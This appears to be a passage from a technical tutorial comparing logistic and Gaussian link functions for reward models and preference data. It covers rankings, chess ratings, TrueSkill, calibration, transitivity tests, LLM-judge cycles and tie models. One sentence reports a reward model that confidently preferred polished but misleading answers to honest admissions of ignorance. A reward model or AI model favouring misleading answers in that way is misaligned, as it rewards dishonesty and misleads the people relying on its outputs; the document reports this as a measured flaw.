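Wrong labels on lopsided pairs also affect the fit. Suppose one answer is 6 logistic units better than another, and a rater mistakenly picks the worse one. Under the logistic link, this label pulls the two rewards towards each other with a force of σ(6), which is just under 1. For the Gaussian link in the same units, the pull is

$$\frac{1}{1.702} \times \frac{\varphi(-3.53)}{\Phi(-3.53)} \approx \frac{3.78}{1.702} \approx 2.2$$

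The Gaussian pull is 1.6 at a gap of 4 and 2.9 at a gap of 8, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose raters have compared item A 100 times with an equally good item and 100 times with an item 6 units worse, and the rewards of the other two items are already known. A wins half of the first set and all of the second. Changing one label in the second set from a win to a loss lowers A's fitted reward by 0.04 under the logistic link and by 0.10 under the Gaussian link. Under the Gaussian link, this one mistake in 200 labels lowers A's predicted win rate against the equally good item to about 48%.

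The Gaussian link's stronger reaction would be appropriate if the loss were genuine and the link correct, because the loss would then be strong evidence that the gap is smaller than 6. In data from crowdworkers, this reaction is more likely to be harmful. The logistic link gives only limited protection. It limits how hard a single label can pull on the estimate, but a wrong label on a lopsided pair still pulls about twice as hard as a label on an even match.

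The Gaussian curve can also cause numerical errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual way to compute Φ, using the function erf, rounds the result to zero below about −5.5, or −9.4 in logistic units. Since the loss uses the logarithm of Φ, a single label that the model gave a very low probability can then make the loss infinite and ruin a training run. Statistics packages avoid this with a function that computes log Φ directly. The logistic loss needs a similar precaution, but machine-learning libraries have it built in.

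### Reasons to use the logistic link

People most often choose the logistic curve for convenience. Its gradient is simple and the fitted model's predicted wins equal the actual wins, so the method is easy to program and its results are easy to check.

The logistic link also extends neatly to rankings. If a rater puts A first, B second and C third, we can treat the ranking as a choice of A from all three, followed by a choice of B from the remaining two. Applying Luce's ratio formula at each step gives

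$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B + v_C} \times \frac{v_B}{v_B + v_C}$$

This is the *Plackett-Luce model*, and each additional answer adds only one more fraction. With normal errors, the probability of a ranking of ten answers is a nine-dimensional integral, which software has to approximate.

The simple formula relies on Luce's axiom, so it handles near-duplicates badly, as in the example of the two buses. Its result also depends on whether the rater ranks from best to worst or from worst to best. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 1 and 1. A rater who picks the best answer first produces the order A, B, C 33.3% of the time, while a rater with the same pairwise preferences who eliminates the worst answer first produces it 35.6% of the time. The direction makes no difference under the Gaussian link, because normal errors are symmetric. Yellott (1980) studies this property, called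 reversibility, in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*.

Chess has used both links. Arpad Elo based his system on the normal curve, which Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, presents alongside a table of expected scores. The international federation, FIDE, still uses Elo's tables, while the US federation uses the logistic formula. Sun and colleagues give two reasons for chess's move to the logistic curve, a better fit to results and mathematical convenience. The difference appears only between players of very unequal strength. (The expected score counts a draw as half a win.)

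| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player, normal | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| 600 | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| 800 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Elo's own shortcuts caused errors about as large as the gap between the rescaled logistic and Gaussian curves, which is at most 0.95 percentage points. For example, treating a 200-point advantage as odds of 3 to 1, when the logistic formula gives √10 to 1, is off by 0.97 percentage points, according to the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024).

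Federations that use the normal table avoid the strong Gaussian pull described above, because Elo's update changes a rating by at most the step size K per game. With the normal curve, this update no longer follows the gradient of the likelihood, but it still moves ratings towards the point where expected and actual scores agree. So the sensitivity to wrong labels comes from combining the Gaussian link with maximum likelihood, and someone who wants the link for other reasons can fit it differently.

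### Reasons to use the Gaussian link

The Gaussian link's main advantage is that the sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so an analyst can add further sources of variation to a comparison and still get a Gaussian curve, with a larger spread.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft uses to match players in online games, relies on this throughout. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel introduced it in 2006. The system stores a normal distribution for each player's skill, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s that expresses its uncertainty about the player. A player's performance in one game is skill plus normal noise with standard deviation β. The probability that A beats B is then

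$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

In TrueSkill, new players start with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33, and β is 4.17. If two of them play and draws are impossible, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. The exact distribution after a game isn't normal, so TrueSkill replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The Gaussian link gives simple formulas for both. It also simplifies team games because a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. A sum of Gumbel variables isn't Gumbel, so the logistic model has no equally simple version for teams.

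A second use is to give each item its own variance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fit a Thurstonian model to the choices. They represent the utility of each outcome by a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, which is Thurstone's Case III. If the language model chooses erratically when one outcome is involved, that outcome can have a large variance while the others keep small ones. Separate variances can also account for the earlier example of the joke that divided the raters, where no single curve could fit the choices.

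Giving each outcome its own variance makes a close fit less informative, because it doubles the number of free parameters from n − 1 to 2n − 2. With four outcomes, the model has six free parameters for six pairs, which leaves no degrees of freedom to test the fit. *Utility Engineering* argues that language models have increasingly coherent preferences as they get larger. A close fit with separate variances is weaker evidence for that claim than an equally close fit of Case V to the same choices would be.

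If the model also allows correlations, different parameter values may imply the same choice probabilities. Tsai's *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment* discusses this lack of uniqueness and how to check whether the data can determine the parameters.

An analyst can divide the reward difference by a pair-specific spread and then apply the logistic curve. The predictions would be similar, but they would no longer follow from assuming Gumbel noise. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) adds covariances between competitors to a ranking of Chatbot Arena models, so the approach is useful for leaderboards too.

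### Does the logistic link make uncertainty harder to estimate?

In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) choose the Gaussian link for a stronger reason. CUPID helps a user find a suitable language model by showing answers from two models at a time and asking which is better. The user will answer only a few questions, so CUPID has to choose each pair carefully. It scores each model by its estimated reward plus a multiple of the uncertainty in that estimate, so that models with uncertain estimates also have a chance to be shown.

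CUPID starts with a *Gaussian process* prior, a joint normal distribution over all the rewards in which similar models have correlated rewards. A vote for one model therefore also changes the estimated rewards of similar models. Positive correlation makes the gap between two rewards less uncertain. If two rewards each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of the gap is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2.

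In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry models mainly give point estimates and offer "limited support for principled posterior uncertainty estimation", whereas the Gaussian link combines cleanly with Gaussian process priors. We can test this by repeating CUPID's own calculation with a different link.

The first step combines the prior with the votes to give a *posterior*, the distribution of plausible rewards after seeing the data. CUPID can't do this exactly. The Gaussian link multiplied by a normal prior doesn't give a normal posterior, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as intractable. They use a *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at that peak.

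The same approximation works with the logistic link. The item from the previous section that won all ten comparisons against an average opponent has a standard normal prior, and its posterior peaks at 1.63. The curvature there is 1 from the prior plus 10 × 0.84 × 0.16 from the comparisons, or 2.37, so the approximate standard deviation is 1/√2.37 = 0.65. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives a mean of 1.71 and a standard deviation of 0.66. The approximation is good even with only ten comparisons that all went the same way.

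In the second step, CUPID predicts a new comparison by averaging the link over the uncertainty in the gap. Here the Gaussian link does have an advantage. If the gap has mean m and variance τ², and the link is Φ(d), then

$$\int \Phi(d)\, N(d \mid m, \tau^2)\, dd = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \tau^2}}\right)$$

where N(d | m, τ²) is the normal density. The uncertainty acts as one more normal error and pulls the prediction towards 50%. The logistic link has no exact formula for this average, but a standard approximation is

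$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\tau^2/8}}\right)$$

For a reward gap with mean 2 and variance 1, the approximation for the logistic curve gives a preference probability of 84.48%, and numerical integration gives 84.45%. Ignoring the uncertainty in the gap would give 88.1%. The Gaussian curve's closed form therefore avoids an error of 0.03 percentage points in this example. The Laplace approximation in the first step, which both curves need, can introduce a larger error.

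Bayesian versions of the logistic model are also well established. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (2017) studies which priors to use with it. Varin and Firth fit both logistic and Gaussian models with a ridge penalty, which acts as a normal prior. They set the penalty's strength by *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the spread of the prior from the comparisons themselves. In their simulations, this method predicts much better than ordinary maximum likelihood.

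Chess has used Bayesian logistic ratings for decades. Mark Glickman's Glicko system gives each player a rating and a *rating deviation*, which plays the same role as the standard deviation in TrueSkill. *Rating formulae for ICCF system 2025* (2025), the rules for international correspondence chess, describes a similar system that also models draws. Each player has a normal prior, centred on the current rating, with the rating deviation as its standard deviation. The update uses only routine arithmetic. It averages over each opponent's uncertain rating by evaluating it at two points, then takes one Newton step towards the peak of the posterior.

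CUPID's criticism fairly describes common practice, since most reward models trained with the logistic loss output a single number with no measure of uncertainty. But a reward model trained the same way with the Gaussian loss would also output a single number. A measure of uncertainty comes from the prior and the posterior calculation, which a developer can add to either link.

Nguyen and colleagues also object to logistic models that divide the reward difference by an adjustable *temperature* before applying the curve, because users tune the temperature by trial and error. But the temperature is just the noise scale, and CUPID's own formula has a noise scale σ in the same position. For a system that already uses a Gaussian process, the Gaussian link is still sensible because it makes the final formula exact and the code shorter. A team with a working logistic model doesn't need to switch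 to get error bars.

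## Testing whether the data fit the model

The easiest check of a fitted model requires only comparisons that the analyst held out of the fit. Stronger checks require many labels on the same pair, but most preference datasets for language models have only one label per pair.

### Calibration on held-out pairs

A model is *calibrated* if its percentages come true. Among all the pairs where it predicts a 70% preference, raters should choose the favoured answer 70% of the time. To check this, an analyst sorts the held-out pairs into groups by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share of choices that went that way. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by group size:

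$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\big|\text{observed share}_g - \text{average prediction}_g\big|$$

Preference datasets usually store the chosen answer first. If every prediction is the probability that the chosen answer wins, the observed share of wins is 100% in every group, so the comparison can't test calibration. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this by entering each pair twice, in both orders and with opposite labels. The second copy adds no information, so the sample size is still the number of original pairs. With 500 pairs spread evenly over ten groups, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model a calibration error of about 4 percentage points.

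*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) includes an early calibration curve for reward models, which plots accuracy against the difference in score. Models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness followed the logistic curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning that raters agreed with them a little more often than predicted. The researchers took this as a reason to trust the scores during training, within the range they had checked. But on a separate set of test comparisons, their model was confidently wrong three times, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

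Recently reported calibration errors vary widely, partly because the studies measure different things. *RewardUQ* trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. Calibration errors were below 10 points, and the smaller models were slightly overconfident in their firm predictions. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real users' interactions, reports an error below 3 points on another benchmark, but only after refitting the logistic curve on half of the test data. This shows that score differences can be converted into good probabilities, but not that the raw scores already give them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports errors of 26.7 points for a baseline model and 10.6 and 5.2 for two versions of its own model, but it compares predictions with quality tiers (bad, normal and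 good) instead of pairwise choices.

Another problem with benchmarks is that they designate one answer in each pair as correct. If a model rightly predicts that 80% of raters would choose that answer, it looks underconfident, because the benchmark counts that answer as the winner every time. To test whether the model describes the raters, a developer should use held-out labels from those same raters.

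### What good calibration can hide

A calibration check averages over pairs, so errors can cancel. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) gives an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. The forecasts look perfectly calibrated, although they are wrong for both kinds of day.

A calibration check can completely miss a circular preference. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, the best-fitting rewards are all equal and every prediction is 50%. When each pair is entered in both orders, the first item listed wins exactly half the time, so the calibration error is zero even though the model is wrong by 25 percentage points on every pair.

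The three-answer data from the section on fitting show a milder version of this. The logistic fit is 3.8 points too low for A over B and for B over C, and 3.8 points too high for A over C. If all three pairs fall into one group, the average prediction is 78.7% and the observed share is 80%, a gap of only 1.3 points.

Grouping the results by item instead doesn't reveal the problem, because the logistic fit makes each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Grouping is more useful for reward models, which don't fit a separate reward for each item. *CHARM* (2025) groups answers by the language model that wrote them, then compares each language model's win rate under the reward model with the rate implied by its Chatbot Arena rating. This exposes reward models that overvalue one language model's answers.

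On two datasets of rankings, one about films and one about politics, *Calibrated Preference Learning* also found that converting pairwise predictions into a single set of Plackett-Luce strengths made calibration poor. The predictions came from the best-calibrated method for pairs, which learned a separate predictor for each pair of items. The researchers attribute the poor calibration to the practice of splitting rankings into pairs.

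Good calibration is also weak evidence about which link is right, because careless clicks can hide the difference between the logistic and Gaussian links even among lopsided pairs. At a gap of 4 logistic units, the logistic link predicts about 9 more upsets per 1,000 held-out pairs than the Gaussian, and raters who click the wrong answer 1% of the time would add about as many.

### The cycle test

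If raters have compared each pair among three answers A, B and C many times, the analyst can test the additivity rule directly. The reward difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C should equal the difference between A and C, apart from chance variation.

The three-answer data have 100 comparisons per pair:

| Pair | Share | Log-odds | Variance | Gaussian score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
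| A over B | 75% | 1.099 | 0.053 | 0.674 | 0.019 |
| B over C | 80% | 1.386 | 0.063 | 0.842 | 0.020 |
| A over C | 85% | 1.735 | 0.078 | 1.036 | 0.023 |
| Miss (AB + BC − AC) | | 0.75 | 0.194 | 0.48 | 0.062 |

With n comparisons, the variance is approximately 1/(np(1 − p)) for a log-odds and p(1 − p)/(nφ(x)²) for a Gaussian score x. The three pairs are independent, so their variances add, and the square root of the sum is the standard error of the difference between the predicted and observed values.

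The miss is 0.75 with a standard error of 0.44 (z = 1.7) under the logistic link, and 0.48 with a standard error of 0.25 (z = 1.9) under the Gaussian link. If the rule held, chance would produce misses at least this large about 9% of the time in the logistic case and about 5.5% in the Gaussian. Neither result rejects its link at the usual 5% level, and the small difference between them is no reason to prefer the logistic.

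With 400 comparisons per pair and the same percentages, the standard errors halve and the z values double to 3.4 and 3.8. If either link were correct, misses this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 datasets, so the analyst should reject both. The analyst needs about 270 comparisons per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a true departure of this size under the logistic link.

### What a rejection shows about the curve

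Suppose the larger dataset has led us to reject both links. We still don't know why they fit poorly. The data satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so some increasing curve fits them exactly. The heavy-tailed Cauchy curve comes close. It predicts that A beats C 87% of the time, which is only 1.2 standard errors from the observed percentage even with 400 comparisons per pair.

Careless raters could produce the same percentages. If 28% of the labels were random clicks and the rest followed the logistic link, the observed shares would be 75%, 80% and 85%. Unequal noise across the three comparisons could also produce them. Three items compared pairwise aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. More items help, because a single link function then has to give reward differences that add up consistently around every loop of comparisons.

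*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a reward model can be misspecified. Either the preference probabilities don't follow the assumed curve in the reward difference, or they do but the chosen network can't represent the reward. The cycle test uses only the raters' percentages, so the network can't cause a failure.

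Passing the test is weak evidence that the rewards are right. In Thurstone's example of three increasingly ambiguous specimens, fitting Case V gives equal estimates for two gaps when one is actually 1.5 times the other. The three percentages come close to fitting Case V exactly, so an analyst would need about 5,000 comparisons per pair for an 80% chance of detecting the error.

### Mosteller's test for all the loops at once

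A leaderboard has too many triangles to test one by one. With 53 language models, there are 23,426, and about 1,170 of them would fail at the 5% level by chance even if the preference model were exactly right, so an analyst who searches for a failure can expect to find one.

In 1951 the statistician Frederick Mosteller published a single test for the whole table of percentages. He designed it for Thurstone's Case V, but the same calculation works with other links. The analyst fits the rewards and then adds up the squared differences between observed and fitted percentages, after a transformation that gives every percentage about the same variance:

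$$X^2 = \sum_{i<j} 4\,n_{ij}\left(\arcsin\sqrt{\hat p_{ij}} - \arcsin\sqrt{F(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat p_{ij}$ is the observed share of comparisons between i and j that i won, $n_{ij}$ is the number of those comparisons, and $\hat r_i$ is the fitted reward. If the model is right, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution. When raters have compared every pair among n items, this distribution has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, one for each independent constraint the model places on the percentages.

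For the three-answer data, X² is 3.7 under the Gaussian link and 2.9 under the logistic link, both below the 5% cutoff of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. Their square roots, 1.9 and 1.7, match the z values from the cycle test because three items form only one loop.

The chi-square approximation is accurate only when every pair has a reasonable number of comparisons. With enough data, the goodness-of-fit test will reject any model, because no real group of raters follows a formula exactly. The analyst therefore also needs to know how far the data depart from the model.

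### Makur and Singh's test for any given link

Anuran Makur and Japneet Singh build their test around a measure of that size. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, they define the *separation distance* between the true preference probabilities and a model with link F as

$$\inf_{r}\,\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)} \big(p_{ij} - F(r_i - r_j)\big)^2}$$

The sum runs over the compared pairs in both orders, and "inf" means that we choose the rewards that make the distance as small as possible, within fixed bounds. Dividing by the number of items n gives roughly the typical error in a predicted probability. If the percentages in the three-answer data were the true probabilities, the logistic fit would be off by 0.038 in each of six entries. The distance would be about 0.093, or 0.031 after dividing by 3. (The closest rewards are hard to find exactly, but Makur and Singh prove that the maximum-likelihood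 rewards come within a constant factor of the smallest distance.)

The test has four steps.

1. Split each pair's labels into two halves.
2. Fit the rewards to the first half by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the second half to estimate the squared distance between the true probabilities and the fitted ones.
4. Reject the model if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

If A wins Z of k held-out comparisons, the obvious estimate of p² in step 3 is (Z/k)², but chance variation makes it too large on average. With p = 0.5 and k = 10, it averages 0.275 instead of 0.25. The test instead uses Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), the proportion of pairs of these comparisons in which A won both. This averages exactly p² but requires at least two held-out comparisons, so the test ignores any pair of items with fewer.

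Makur and Singh also work out how small a departure any test could detect. They look for the smallest typical error at which some test can keep its worst-case chance of a false alarm and its worst-case chance of a miss to a total of at most one half. When every pair has k comparisons, this error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

Quadrupling the comparisons per pair halves the smallest detectable error, and so does quadrupling the number of items. The theory doesn't specify the constant in the rejection threshold, but simulations suggest rejecting the model when the estimated squared distance exceeds about 0.75n/k. For 21 items with 200 comparisons per pair, this threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the comparisons form a single ring, so that each item is compared with only two others, the known upper and lower limits on the smallest detectable error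 no longer match, so its exact size is unknown.

For real data, Makur and Singh set the threshold by simulation. They draw random rewards, use the model to generate datasets with the same number of comparisons per pair as the real data, and calculate the statistic for each dataset. The threshold is the value that 95% of the simulated statistics fall below.

Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, starting with the five language models that appeared most often and working up to 21. They repeated the test with many random splits of the labels. For the smaller groups, only about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold under either link. With 21 models, about 60% did. They conclude that both links describe groups of around nine models well but deviate significantly for larger groups.

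There are two reasons for caution about that conclusion. First, the test becomes more sensitive as items are added, so data with the same typical error could pass with nine models and fail with 21. Second, Makur and Singh treated "i against j" and "j against i" as separate comparisons, depending on which answer users saw first. A general preference for the first answer would then count as a departure from the model, although an extra parameter for position could account for it.

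The second dataset covers the 12 basketball teams with the most NBA games since 2002. Both link functions fitted the data from a short run of recent seasons, but the test rejected them more often as seasons were added. A team's players change over the years, so a fixed strength is unlikely to describe it for long.

For analysts who only need to test the logistic link, the earlier *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test based on the eigenvectors of a matrix of win rates. In simulations with 10 comparisons per pair, it performed about as well as the newer test. A version of the newer test that used all the labels for both fitting and testing made fewer errors than either, but the proofs cover only the version that splits the labels between the two steps.

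### Circular preferences in people

The evidence that human preferences are intransitive is more mixed than Ye and colleagues suggest. They write that it "consistently demonstrates" intransitivity, and cite experiments by Kenneth May in 1954 and Amos Tversky in 1969.

May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Partner X beat Y by 39 votes to 23, Y beat Z by 57 to 5, and Z beat X by 33 to 29. The majority preference was therefore circular, as were the individual choices of 17 students. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the log-odds around the loop should sum to zero, but here they sum to 3.1, with a standard error of 0.6. That standard error assumes the three votes were independent, but the same students voted on each pair.

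Tversky used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last. He selected eight of 18 students whose choices in a preliminary session suggested this pattern, and showed them each pair 20 times. Most behaved as he had predicted.

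Critics have questioned both the statistics and the interpretation. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a test better suited to the hypothesis, and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in only one of the eight students. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that even a real violation doesn't prove that a person ever holds a circular preference. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C on some days, B, C, A on others and C, A, B on the rest always has a consistent ranking. Over time, though, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Such mixtures of rankings must satisfy

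$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$$

and nearly all of the 18 people in their own experiment did so.

Settling this dispute would tell someone fitting a latent reward less than it might seem to, because the inequality is far weaker than additivity. The three-answer data satisfy the inequality easily, since 0.75 + 0.80 − 0.85 = 0.70, but with enough comparisons they would rule out both standard links. People's choices can therefore fail to fit the logistic curve even if their rankings are consistent at every moment.

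### Circular preferences in language-model judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare answers from sets of three language models. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21–23% in both cases. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were barely more consistent than chance. Xu and colleagues found that the judges' preference for answers in one position partly explained the cycles.

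Both judges date from 2023, and stronger judges seem to be more consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and a cycle rate of 2% for one set of GPT-4o labels.

Xu and colleagues also averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions and found no cycles among the win rates of 20 language models. But the averages still violated additivity, and the ranking depended on which language model served as the common opponent. Although the logistic model didn't fit exactly, fitting it to comparisons between every pair gave a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's than using a common opponent did, with a rank correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%.

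The number of cycles is a poor test of the logistic model, because noisy choices produce cycles even when the model is right. If raters label each pair once, they produce a cycle 12.2% of the time at the logistic probabilities fitted to the three-answer data, and 13.3% of the time at the observed percentages. The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under the logistic link, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as its reverse, but at the observed percentages the two have probabilities of 9.0% and 4.3%.

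*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes an older measure that compares a judge with random guessing, Kendall and Smith's *coefficient of consistency*. It is based on the number of circular triples in a full set of comparisons, and is 1 if there are none and 0 if there are as many as possible. With seven items, the maximum is 14 circular triples, and a judge who guesses at random produces 8.75 on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.375. The calculation needs only one label per pair, but the judge must compare every item with every other.

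### Why one label per pair is not enough

Ordinary reward-model data don't meet these requirements. With only one label per pair, the observed share is 0% or 100%, so the log-odds are infinite, and Makur and Singh's test would discard every pair. In a dataset like HH-RLHF, each answer also appears in only one comparison, so the comparisons form no loops. Held-out calibration is the only check in this section that works with such data.

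A developer who has three answers to each prompt and one label for each pair can also check the direction of the cycles. Suppose A, B and C always come from the same three language models. Under the logistic link, the two directions are equally likely for every prompt, even if the rewards differ between prompts. With the percentages from the example, 1,000 prompts would produce about 90 cycles in one direction and 43 in the other, a difference of about four standard errors. The check misses departures that favour one direction on some prompts and the opposite direction on others.

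### Designing a repeated-label subset

A modest number of repeated labels is enough for the stronger tests. With 2,700 extra labels, less than 2% of the size of HH-RLHF, a developer could reasonably take 30 prompts with three answers each and collect 30 labels for each of the 90 pairs.

- Choose the prompts at random from the training data, so that the result applies to the rest of it.
- Decide which answer is A, B or C before collecting the labels, for instance by ordering them by the reward model's score. Ordering them by the new labels would bias the test.
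- Give the three pairs from a prompt to different raters, so that the results are independent, and randomise which answer comes first.
- Ask some raters to judge the same pair again a week later, which helps to separate wavering from disagreement.

If an AI judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, asking it 30 times gives no more information than asking it once. To learn more, the developer has to vary the judge or the instructions, or read the probabilities that the judge assigns to each verdict.

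The developer then adds half a win to each side, so that no log-odds are infinite, and calculates the miss around each loop. Averaging the misses detects a departure that goes the same way on most prompts, as it would if the curve were wrong. If every prompt had the percentages from the three-answer example, the average miss would be about five standard errors from zero. Departures in different directions would cancel in the average, so the developer should also square each prompt's z value and add the squares. If the model is right, this total approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per prompt.

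The same 2,700 labels could cover fewer prompts more thoroughly, or more prompts thinly. The table assumes a miss of 0.75 on every prompt.

| Prompts | Labels per pair | Chance that the sum of squares detects it | Chance that an 85% preference looks unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 97% | Almost none |
| 30 | 30 | 83% | 1% |
| 90 | 10 | 55% | 20% |

Using ten prompts gives the most powerful test, but those prompts may not represent the rest of the data. With only 10 labels per pair, the chi-square approximation is poor. None of these designs has enough comparisons per pair to distinguish the logistic curve from the Gaussian, which takes thousands.

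The repeated labels are also useful for judging the reward model. If raters prefer the better answer 75%, 80% and 85% of the time on three pairs, even a perfect model can predict only 80% of individual labels, so an accuracy of 78% would be close to the ceiling. If the reward differences implied by the observed shares sum to zero around each loop, but the reward model's predictions are still far from those shares, the developer should look for the problem in the network or its training data before changing the link.

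## Ties, careless answers and raters who disagree

Raters declare ties, click at random, miss things and disagree with one another, so an analyst can expect some departures from the basic formula before running any test. Changing the link function doesn't fix any of these problems. Ties and random clicks need only one extra parameter each. Inattention and disagreement are harder to handle, because the analyst often can't tell from the labels what went wrong or whose preferences the fitted reward represents.

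### Ties

Users declared a tie in 31% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons analysed in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026). Analysts commonly delete ties or count each one as half a win for both sides, and the choice affects the rewards. Suppose A wins 60 comparisons with B, loses 10 and ties 30. Deleting the ties leaves odds of 6 to 1, a reward gap of 1.79 under the logistic link. Counting them as half wins gives 75 wins to 25, a gap of 1.10.

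P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published a model in 1967 that treats a tie as a difference too small to notice. The rater declares a tie unless one answer seems better by more than a threshold η. With d for the reward difference r(A) − r(B),

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = F(d - \eta) \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = F(-d - \eta) \qquad P(\text{tie}) = F(d + \eta) - F(d - \eta)$$

Rao and Kupper used the logistic curve, but the same construction works with the Gaussian.

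Roger Davidson's model of 1970 adds a third term to Zermelo's ratio. With strengths $v = e^{r}$,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B + \nu\sqrt{v_A v_B}} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{v_A v_B}}{v_A + v_B + \nu\sqrt{v_A v_B}}$$

The square root is the geometric mean of the two strengths, and ν sets how common ties are. Among comparisons that don't end in a tie, A's odds against B are still $v_A/v_B$, so these comparisons follow the logistic link exactly. Under Davidson's model we can therefore delete the ties without biasing the estimated rewards, though this discards evidence about which answers are close.

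For the 100 comparisons above, Davidson's model gives a gap of 1.79 and the logistic Rao-Kupper model gives 1.30. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives a gap that is too small under either model.

The two models also differ in how quickly the probability of a tie falls as the reward gap between the answers grows. If equally good answers tie 30% of the time, η is 0.62 and ν is 0.86.

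| A's share of decisive comparisons | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 88% | 17% | 22% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% |

An analyst can choose between the two models by checking how often raters declare ties when one item is clearly better. If ties are still common on these pairs, some raters are probably using the tie button to skip the question, and neither model describes that behaviour.

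### Graded answers

The threshold idea extends to answers such as "slightly better". Suppose raters must choose among four grades, with no ties. A rater calls A "better" if it seems better by more than τ, and "slightly better" if the difference is between 0 and τ:

$$P(\text{better}) = F(d - \tau) \qquad P(\text{slightly better}) = F(d) - F(d - \tau)$$

The two "worse" grades mirror these. With the logistic link, a gap of 1 and τ = 1.5, raters say "better" 38% of the time, "slightly better" 35%, "slightly worse" 19% and "worse" 8%. The fit estimates τ together with the rewards. This is an *ordinal* model, because it uses the order of the grades without assuming they are equally spaced. It does assume that all raters mean the same thing by "slightly". An analyst who doubts this can give each rater a separate τ if there are enough labels.

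Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give an example of developers discarding grades. Meta's Llama team collected four levels of preference, then treated the top two as the same during the training of Llama 3 and dropped the other two. Liu and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number z between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and minimize

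$$-z \log \sigma(d) - (1 - z) \log \sigma(-d)$$

A full win (z = 1) always pushes the reward gap up. A label of 0.75 pulls it towards 1.10, where the model predicts a 75% preference, and a tie pulls it towards 0.

The method assumes that the numbers average out to the true preference probability. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, raters who can declare ties might choose A 60% of the time and declare a tie 40% of the time, which averages to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under this assumption, finer grades don't change the expected loss, and Liu and colleagues prove that such grades tighten a standard bound on overfitting. In their experiments, reward models were more accurate when trained on finer grades, and also when a training set of fixed size included some tied pairs.

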